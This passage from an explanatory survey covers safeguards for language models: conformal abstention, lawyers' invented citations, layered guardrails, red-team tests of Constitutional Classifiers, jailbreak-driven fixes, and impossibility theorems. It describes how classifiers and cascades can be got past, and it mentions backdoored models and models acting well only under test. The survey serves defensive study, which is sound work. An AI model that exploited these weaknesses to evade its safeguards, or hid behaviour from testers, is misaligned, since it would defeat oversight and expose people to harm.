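All these detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the model may answer. Conformal methods set that threshold so that a statistical guarantee holds, however the network works. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) applied one to Google's Gemini Pro:

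1. Collect n calibration questions with known answers.
2. For each question, take the model's main answer, sample ten more, and have the model estimate how many of the ten match it. This number is the confidence score.
3. Choose an error target α. Find the lowest threshold at which (w + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where w is the number of calibration questions that reach the threshold and get a wrong answer.
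4. Answer a new question only if its score reaches the threshold.

The method guarantees that the chance of answering the new question wrongly is at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets. In outline, the added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the new answer is also wrong. At most a share α of all the answers are then wrong, and each of the n + 1 questions is equally likely to be the new one.

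That last step assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. This holds if the questions are all drawn independently from the same source, but it fails if users start asking about a new subject or if the developer replaces the model and keeps the old threshold.

The calibration set must also be large enough. With 15 questions and a target of 5%, the fraction in step 3 is at least 1/16, or 6.25%, even if w is zero. The software then has to refuse everything, and in the experiments it did. With their largest calibration sets, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues got these results (the last column is calculated from the two before it):

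| Questions | Error target | Refused | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences (working out when someone was free) | 10% | 11.7% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 20% | 11.5% | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20.5% |

The error rate met the target every time, but it is measured over all questions, and a refused question never counts as an error. In the last row, the system met the target by refusing two-thirds of the trivia questions. It did not get better at choosing which questions to answer, since a fifth of the answers it gave were wrong, about the same share as when it refused almost nothing.

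The reason seems to be that the model consistently repeats the same wrong answers. In another version, the software compared the main answer with each of the ten samples and counted the matches. With a target of 10%, it refused every trivia question. Answering only when all ten samples matched would still have missed the target, so the model must have given the same wrong answer in all ten samples on roughly a tenth of the questions or more. Some of these matches may have been loose, since the model itself judged them. On the reasoning questions, where the errors varied more between samples, refusing some questions did improve accuracy on the rest.

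Xu and colleagues set out to guarantee the more useful quantity, the share of given answers that are correct. Leaving out a small correction, their bound is

(share of right answers kept × model's overall accuracy) / share of questions answered.

Suppose that a model is right on 60% of questions and the software answers half of them. If that half includes 75% of the questions the model gets right, the bound is 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 90%. If the score is useless, the half includes only 50% of them, and the bound is 60%, the accuracy without any safeguard. The mathematics therefore turns a good score into a good guarantee, but it cannot improve a bad score. (The bound also treats the accuracy measured on the calibration questions as exact, which is only approximately right when there are few of them.)

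For longer answers, a conformal filter removes doubtful claims instead of refusing to answer. It splits the answer into claims, scores each one, deletes those below a threshold and joins the rest. This guarantees that all the remaining claims are true with probability at least 1 − α. An empty answer counts as true, and Chen and colleagues found that the filter often deleted every claim when the target was strict.

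They also tested what happens when exchangeability fails. When they calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on claims from a smaller model, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including similar false claims in the calibration data restored the guarantee, but the filter then left many more answers empty. This fix also requires developers to know in advance which errors to expect, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

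### Checks by tools and people

Software can test some claims exactly. A calculator can check a sum, a program can run code that a model wrote, and a legal database can confirm that a case exists. These checks are fast and inexpensive, and they catch even errors that the model repeats every time. However, they cover only the part of a claim that a program can test. A database lookup detects an invented case but not a misdescribed real one. Court filings contain both, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*.

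Human checking is the remaining safeguard, and court records are the best public evidence of how well it works. Lawyers are responsible for what they file, and they can look up every case they cite. Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, maintains a database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented content. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (December 2025) put the total at about 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. By 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), the database had 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States. These totals do not give a failure rate, because they include only the errors that somebody caught and nobody knows how many filings involve AI. They may be rising partly because more lawyers use AI and more judges look for its mistakes.

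Warnings have not stopped the problem. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn notes that it persists despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Penalties have not stopped it either:

- In August 2026 a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, as Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports.
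- In October a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already ended the case as a sanction.
- In November the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended a lawyer indefinitely for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, as Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes.

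In a Delaware case, three lawyers were responsible for a brief that cited invented authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the local lawyer received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for the errors. Several lawyers can be responsible for a document without all of them checking it. An invented citation also looks just like a real one, so someone has to look up each case, not just read the brief carefully. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule that explicitly requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately, though lawyers still need to find time to do so.

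The main drawback of human checking is the time it takes, which does not fall much as models improve. To find the errors, a user has to check every answer whether one in six is wrong or one in a hundred, and will probably be less alert by the end of a hundred. Checking every answer can use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

Every safeguard misses some errors, so *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends layering them in medical use to reduce the risk, not eliminate it. A second layer helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. Two detectors that each catch 80% of false statements let through 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones. Repeated sampling and asking the model to review its own answer are likely to share many misses, because both depend on what the model has already learned. A search of outside documents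 complements either method better, since it can contradict an error that the model repeats every time.

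## Safeguards against hostile inputs and what can be proved about them

Shared weaknesses are more dangerous when someone is looking for them. Ordinary users run into a model's mistakes by chance, but an attacker can keep trying prompts until one works. Developers therefore add several different safeguards to a language model and pay people to try to break them. Some theorists have tried to prove that no set of safeguards can be complete.

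### The layers around a deployed model

As the earliest safeguard, developers can remove text on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. This works against prompts of every kind, but it also removes legitimate science, and a user may be able to supply the missing text in the prompt.

In post-training, developers teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. This safeguard needs no extra computation when the model answers. However, the model has to recognise a request as dangerous before refusing it, and jailbreaks can prevent it from doing so.

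Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that read the prompt, the reply or both. Each scores the text for how harmful it seems, and the software blocks the exchange if the score passes a threshold.

Developers can limit the tools an agent may use. If the software gives an agent no permission to send email, no prompt can make it send one, however badly the model misreads its instructions. Developers can also require a person to approve certain actions, such as payments. These limits do not stop the model from writing harmful text, and each one makes the agent less useful.

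The last layer is monitoring. Staff and software search past conversations for signs of misuse, close accounts, and retrain the classifiers on attacks they find.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, counts all five layers as guardrails. The most detailed public measurements are for classifiers.

### Testing Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces Anthropic's classifiers against weapons-related misuse. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes many examples of both kinds, and software translates and rewords them. Developers then fine-tune two classifiers on these examples. One reads the prompt, and the other scores the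 reply after every token, so it can stop a reply partway through. To deal with a new danger, developers rewrite the list and retrain the classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on nearly every question in a field. They reason that making a weapon takes many steps. If someone had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the chances were independent, they would get all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because it works at every step.

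They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from the replies of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it earned at least half the average score of those replies.

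The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report contained more than five. A good classifier can also fail because of the software around it. One report seemed at first to have succeeded completely, but it had benefited from a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

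The prototype was too strict to use, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to below 5%. The prototype had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks, but nobody had asked people to try to break the practical version.

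They also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the human test:

| Safeguards in place | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Trained refusal | 14% |
| Trained refusal and a classifier on prompts | 2% |
| Trained refusal and classifiers on prompts and replies | 0.5% |

Trained refusal probably looks weaker here than it is. The participants wrote these prompts for a model already trained to refuse, so they had little reason to submit requests it would obviously reject.

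### A successor with lower computing costs

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had found four universal jailbreaks against the older design at a practical setting. The jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours' work each and drew out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The older design judged prompts and replies separately, but some exchanges looked harmless unless a classifier read both together. The new classifiers therefore read the reply in the context of the prompt.

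This made each check more expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheap first stage. It is a linear probe, similar to those that researchers use to detect hallucination, and it scores each exchange from the guarded model's activity at every layer. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe costs almost nothing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion. The software averages the score over recent tokens, which prevents one odd token from blocking a whole reply. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the final score is

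0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The table compares four designs. A serious flaw is an attack that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Serious flaws found | Attackers' queries | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Computing cost, older design = 100 |
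|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, prompts and replies separate | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

If the older design added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, as Sharma and colleagues measured for theirs, the newest would add less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the improvement to 0.05% is smaller than a comparison with 0.38% suggests.

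The improvement in robustness is less certain, because only one flaw turned up in the newest system. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 flaws on average, but one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The questions and payments also changed between tests, and the systems guarded different models.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest system in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. That is encouraging, but, as with adaptive testing of image classifiers, the result depends on how hard people tried. Participants in the paid programme also failed to find one for the two-stage design without the probe, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

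Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% when it answered in the form one attack required, and to 49% in the form another required. The difference worried them because other attacks might reduce the model's abilities even less.

A refusal rate of 0.05% still affects many people. If a service handles ten million conversations a day and one in a million is dangerous, the classifier would block about 5,000 conversations a day, of which at most ten would be dangerous.

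### Independent layers and shared blind spots

Three filters that each miss 5% of attacks would together let through

0.05³ = 0.0125%,

or one attack in 8,000, if their misses were independent. Now suppose that all three have the same blind spot, which covers 1% of attacks. Each still misses 5% overall, so it misses about 4% of the attacks outside the blind spot, and together they let through

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404³ ≈ 1.007%.

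This is about 80 times as many. Adding more filters with the same blind spot could never bring the figure below 1%.

Both calculations assume that attacks arrive at random, but an attacker who finds a prompt in the blind spot can keep using it and succeed almost every time. Even if the filters are independent, an attacker with a 0.0125% chance per attempt has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 independent attempts. If monitoring closes the account after 100 attempts, the chance falls to 1.2%, although the attacker may open another account.

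As with detectors of false statements, layers help most when they depend on different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, probably because the probe uses the guarded model's internal activity, while the classifiers use only the text. Limits on tools differ even more because they do not depend on interpreting language.

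A second classifier does not always add a second layer of protection, however. In the newest system, an exchange that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the second classifier, so an attacker needs to fool only the probe. If the first stage of a simple cascade misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of the rest, the cascade misses 6.9% in total, which is worse than either stage alone. A cascade mainly saves computation, and developers have to set the first stage's threshold low enough to send almost anything suspicious to the second.

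### Vassilev's theorem

In May 2026, *IEEE Security & Privacy* published a proof by Vassilev, a scientist at NIST. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts", meaning that some prompt will always get through.

The proof starts with a policy Π that forbids some prompts. Γ is the set of forbidden prompts. A checker C examines a statement T and a proposed proof p, and C(T, p) = 1 exactly when T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. Vassilev treats every guardrail as a checker. The theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement T about a forbidden prompt such that

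C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

This adapts the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules that is rich enough for arithmetic, and that a computer could apply, leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses a version from 1974 by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs:

1. Γ is infinite, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt can produce a longer prompt that the policy also forbids.
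2. Choose a number n. For a forbidden prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
3. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. T is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
4. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
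5. Writing n into this program takes only about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
6. If this program ever output a prompt x, it would be a short program that outputs x, and T would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search never succeeds, and T has no proof that the checker accepts for any forbidden prompt.

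For example, if the fixed part takes a million bits and n is a billion, writing n takes only 30 more bits. The program is then about a thousandth of the length that T requires.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof, because the unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is forbidden. If a policy forbids every prompt containing the letter q, a one-line filter enforces it perfectly. Γ is still infinite and the theorem still holds, since no checker can prove that certain prompts containing a q require long programs, but the filter blocks all of those prompts.

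A guardrail that blocks every prompt is another finite guardrail that nobody can evade. A theorem about useful guardrails would need to define harm independently of what the policy blocks and require the guardrail to accept most harmless prompts.

Vassilev also gives a version for real models, whose prompts must fit in a context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. This version has a further problem, which is that it can work only for a checker much smaller than the window. The search program in step 4 includes the checker, so n has to be larger than the checker. A classifier with a billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits, while a window of a million tokens holds about 4 million characters, or 32 million bits. Any prompt in that window can be printed by a program of only a little over 32 million bits that contains the prompt. For any n larger than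 the classifier, T is therefore false for every prompt, and there is no unprovable truth left.

The conclusion may still be true. Vassilev argues separately, and more persuasively, that language is ambiguous and that people can express the same intention in endless ways. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. These results are about particular systems, but they support concern about guardrails better than the theorem does.

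Even if every guardrail could be bypassed by some prompt, that would not show how often guardrails fail or how much work an attacker has to do. The claim would be true of a guardrail that fails in a minute and of one that takes a thousand years to break, just as the claim that every language model makes some error is true of good and bad models. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt.

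Testers can measure how much effort an attack takes. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers found a way past every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

### Rulebooks for programs that agents write

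*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that a statement about safety can itself be unprovable. In the paper's setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for allowing programs and one for forbidding them. Every decision needs a certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check in finite time.

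Goldbach's conjecture, still an open problem in November 2026, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that tests these numbers one by one and performs a forbidden action if it finds a counterexample is safe only if the conjecture is true. If the program ever performs the action, a record of the run proves that it was unsafe, but a million steps without incident don't prove that the next step will be safe.

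There is no general way round this. If a rulebook could certify every safe program and no unsafe one, it could also certify, for every computation that runs forever, that it will never stop. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules this out. Pérez-Acle works through three requirements:

| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
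|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, within a time limit | Yes | Yes |

The time limit makes every program checkable, but checking some takes about as long as running them for the whole limit. Pérez-Acle also proves that any rulebook of n bits that never approves an unsafe program fails to approve some safe program of about n bits, so no rulebook, however long, approves every safe program.

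A gatekeeper can still be useful, but it needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and excludes everything it must refuse. It can allow or refuse any other program. For example, it could accept only programs with no forbidden operation anywhere in their code. It would then refuse the Goldbach program even if the conjecture is true, which is acceptable because nobody needs that program. Limits on an agent's tools work similarly.

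Pérez-Acle notes that the theorem gives no probability of harm and does not show that deployed agents fail. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty seldom arose, and producing it took deliberately constructed programs. This rarity is less reassuring for safeguards against attackers, who construct difficult cases on purpose.

### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) had already replied to earlier arguments of this kind in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always behaves acceptably. This follows from Rice's theorem, which covers every nontrivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. But they point out that developers can choose which systems to build, and can build ones that always halt.

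A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input has L bits, a computer could in principle check the output for all 2^L inputs, so whether any input produces an unwanted output is decidable. Checking them all is impractical because 100 bits already give more than 10³⁰ inputs, and a short prompt has more than 100 bits.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check each output as it appears. Let J(i, o) be a judge that returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input i, and let o⁺ be a default reply that the judge accepts. The system returns

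o if J(i, o) = 1, and o⁺ otherwise.

Every output provably passes the judge J, whatever the model does. This result describes an output classifier fairly well, but it guarantees only that the reply passes J, and in a deployed system J is a trained classifier that an attacker may be able to fool. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

Agents create another difficulty because they run a model repeatedly. An agent that runs until the model signals that it has finished may never stop, so the judge may never receive a final result. A fixed limit on the number of steps solves this. The judge also has to assess the whole sequence of actions, since steps that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result.

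Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that halting makes only one fixed system checkable. If a system can rewrite itself, no general procedure can tell from its current certificate whether the next version will be safe. The objection is strong for systems that modify themselves without restriction, but it matters less when developers release one fixed version at a time, because they can put an output filter around each one. They still have to test how well the filter's judge works.

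### Monitoring, repair and NIST's advice

NIST takes Vassilev's theorem as a reason to stop treating security as something that developers finish before release. It recommends three continuing activities:

- Teams of testers should look for new adversarial prompts before attackers find them.
- Developers should keep updating the guardrails against the prompts that testers find.
- Organisations should limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly.

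Vassilev says the goal is for new exploits to take more than "attackers' resources" to find. This is sensible advice, and it does not depend on the theorem. Testers have already found flaws in one version of Constitutional Classifiers, and developers designed the next version to remove them.

The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what repair can involve. The model was released on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts how Amazon researchers found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

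CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls the severity of the flaw contested. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it describes the work as routine defence. According to CNAS, the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the flaw and disable access to the model.

The fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The developers knew about this technique and could train against it, so the 99% figure does not show how well the classifier would block a new one.

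Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A prompt that barely gets past the classifier is then likely to obtain something harmless. The margin was unusually wide for Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked and rerouted to a less capable model.

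In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the changes cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions in fields such as virology and toxicology were still sent to that model, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for much of their work. A developer can therefore launch with a crude but strict filter and refine it later, but until then it also blocks some legitimate uses of the stronger model.

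After the June incident, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, a jailbreak's severity depends on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could discover it. The impossibility theorems do not address these factors, which concern the effort an attack takes and its consequences.

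NIST is also working on common terms. In November 2026 it published a draft of a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), its guide to attacks and defences, by Vassilev and four co-authors. The draft classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life at which the attack occurs. It also describes ways to prevent attacks and manage their consequences. NIST intends it as a basis for later standards and practical guides, and is accepting comments until 18 December.

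## The argument over engineering ahead of theory

When NIST advises people to keep testing, repairing and limiting damage, it assumes that they will use AI systems whose safety nobody can prove. Defenders say this is normal, because people ran steam engines before anyone understood thermodynamics, doctors prescribe medicines whose mechanism nobody knows, and people rely on drivers and surgeons who offer no guarantees. Waiting for theory would also deprive people of useful tools and engineers of the experience from which theory often grows. Whether these precedents support relying on guardrails depends on what made each of them safe enough.

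### Steam boilers

High-pressure boilers were in use for decades before anyone understood why they exploded. According to Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022), designers and operators learned mostly from accidents. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, cite an estimate that steamboat explosions killed 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. They also compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance people travelled. These are averages of their yearly rates:

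| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1830–39 | 27 | 292 |
| 1840–49 | 10 | 77 |
| 1850–52 | 8 | 119 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that attempts to add safety devices to boilers failed until engineers understood how boilers generate steam, well after the middle of the nineteenth century. That claim is too strong for steamboats, whose explosion rate fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1820s and the 1840s. Craftsmen made many small improvements without a theory. For example, the main drive shaft originally powered the boiler's water pump too, so the water ran low whenever a boat stopped with its fire still burning, and most explosions happened at or near docks. Crews knew that low water was dangerous long before they knew why, and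 shipbuilders eventually fitted a separate pump.

Simple experiments helped too. Between 1831 and 1836, a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to blow up test boilers in a quarry. The tests disproved a popular theory that boilers burst because the water split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. But few people on the rivers read the results until the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report in 1849.

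Regulation had mixed results. Under an 1838 law, boat owners paid $5 a visit to inspectors who had no criteria to apply. Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no measurable effect. An 1852 law introduced government-paid inspectors, licences for engineers, a safety valve in a locked case, and a yearly test with water at one and a half times the working pressure. Explosions then fell to just over a third of the number expected from the earlier trend, though other changes may explain part of the fall.

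The pressure test worked well because a boiler that holds at 165 pounds per square inch will also hold at 110. One severe test covers all lower pressures until the metal weakens, so a yearly inspection is enough. Nobody has a test like this for a language model, which may refuse an elaborate jailbreak and still comply with a simpler one.

Theory alone did not make boilers safe. Thermodynamics was a mature science by 1880, yet 159 boilers exploded in the United States that year, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people. ASME published its first design rules for boilers in 1915, and 49 states later wrote parts of them into law.

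The falling averages also did not predict the worst accident. More than 1,500 people died when boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865, almost half as many as died in all the explosions from 1816 to 1848.

### Medicines and people

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a company to explain how a drug works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that entered clinical trials in the 1980s and whose action is still partly unclear. But only 49 of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023 (about 8%) had unclear mechanisms, according to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*.

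Drug trials are informative because they test a fixed molecule, at set doses, on people similar to the future patients. Doctors also keep reporting side effects after approval, which matters because a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of missing a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000. A chatbot has no set dose and no short list of approved uses, and its developer may replace the model within months. Unlike a drug in a trial, it may also face people who are trying to make it fail.

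Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, compares the role of testing in aeronautics, medicine and AI. Testing confirms that an aircraft behaves as theory predicts, and in medicine it makes up for gaps in a partial understanding, but in AI it often has to replace understanding. Nguyen adds that scientists in mature fields can usually tell which level a question belongs to, such as the molecule or the cell, whereas the cause of a network's behaviour may lie in single neurons, the training data, the optimiser or some mixture of them.

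Trust in people depends on exams, licences, track records and the penalties for carelessness. People also tend to make different mistakes, so colleagues can catch many of them. Copies of one model share every flaw, so the same error can appear in millions of answers in one day.

People can also be more consistent than AI systems. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, describe a system of AI agents they built to value companies in the style of their colleague Aswath Damodaran. They say Damodaran would give the same valuation if asked several times in a day or two. About two-thirds of the system's valuations fall within 7% of their average. If the spread follows a normal distribution, about one valuation in 20 is more than 14% from the average.

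### The "alchemy" exchange

Machine-learning researchers argued over these precedents in December 2017, after Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won a test-of-time award at the field's main conference. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) recounts that Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy", a growing collection of tricks that work well but researchers understand poorly.

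In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called Rahimi's criticism insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He replied that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. LeCun argued that this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it becomes important in practice.

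LeCun also thought the criticism was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. They turned to methods with better theory but worse results. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

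In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up progress, but saw the problem as one of teaching. Newcomers see entire models that work and have no small, well-understood parts to learn from, so Rahimi wanted "simple experiments" and "simple theorems". In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht added that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, not more mathematics.

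They also corrected one of their own examples, in which a change in how a program rounded numbers had seemed to make training unstable. A colleague found that the cause was an ordinary software bug, which rounded an optimiser setting of 0.999 up to 1 and led to divisions by zero. The correction arguably helps their case, because a simple check explained what had looked like a mystery. The following April, according to Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Rahimi and several collaborators presented a paper with more examples and suggested remedies.

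Both sides wanted better understanding and neither wanted inventors to wait for it, so they disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. LeCun's historical examples are a good argument for inventing things before anyone can explain them, but a weaker one for relying on those inventions. One of his examples is the steam engine, and boiler explosions killed thousands of people.

Cryptography may be a closer precedent than steam engines for hostile inputs, because it also deals with attackers who search for weaknesses. Windows on Theory compares the field before its modern theory to alchemy. Designers of old ciphers had little evidence of security except failed attempts to break them, and codebreakers kept succeeding later. Modern cryptography still depends on unproved assumptions about which calculations are hard. But cryptographers now define exactly what an attacker may do and what counts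 as a break, and they publish their methods for others to attack. Deep-learning researchers have comparable definitions for small changes to images but not for prompts.

### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose that a system fails on a share p of its uses, and that testers draw n independent trials from the same source as those uses. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1%, this chance falls below 5% after about 3,000 trials. A tester who sees 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, the number of failure-free trials required is about 3/p:

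| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 100 |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver's help. It concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. "Probably" is modest here, because a car with exactly that failure rate would pass the test 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below three in a million miles.

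Testing also depends on recognising each failure. If a grader notices only half of a chatbot's false statements, 3,000 answers with no detected errors support an upper bound of 0.2% on the error rate, not 0.1%. Hallucination tests often use another language model as the grader, and it may share the chatbot's misconceptions.

### Why later failures may not resemble tested ones

The calculation assumes that future use will resemble the trials. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them, in which case a million safe miles would be weaker evidence that the next million will be safe.

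Attackers look for what the tests missed. OpenAI spent months evaluating the model behind ChatGPT, yet Dalrymple and colleagues report that users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They add that someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing its trigger. A model might also detect signs of a test and behave well only then. More trials of the same kind would not reveal either problem.

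The evidence also goes out of date. When OpenAI released a model that flattered its users less, Dhar and Sedoc found that their valuation system gave more pessimistic assessments of financial markets. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares current practice to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line, for a product that changes every six months. Chip makers also measure at each step so they can find the one that failed.

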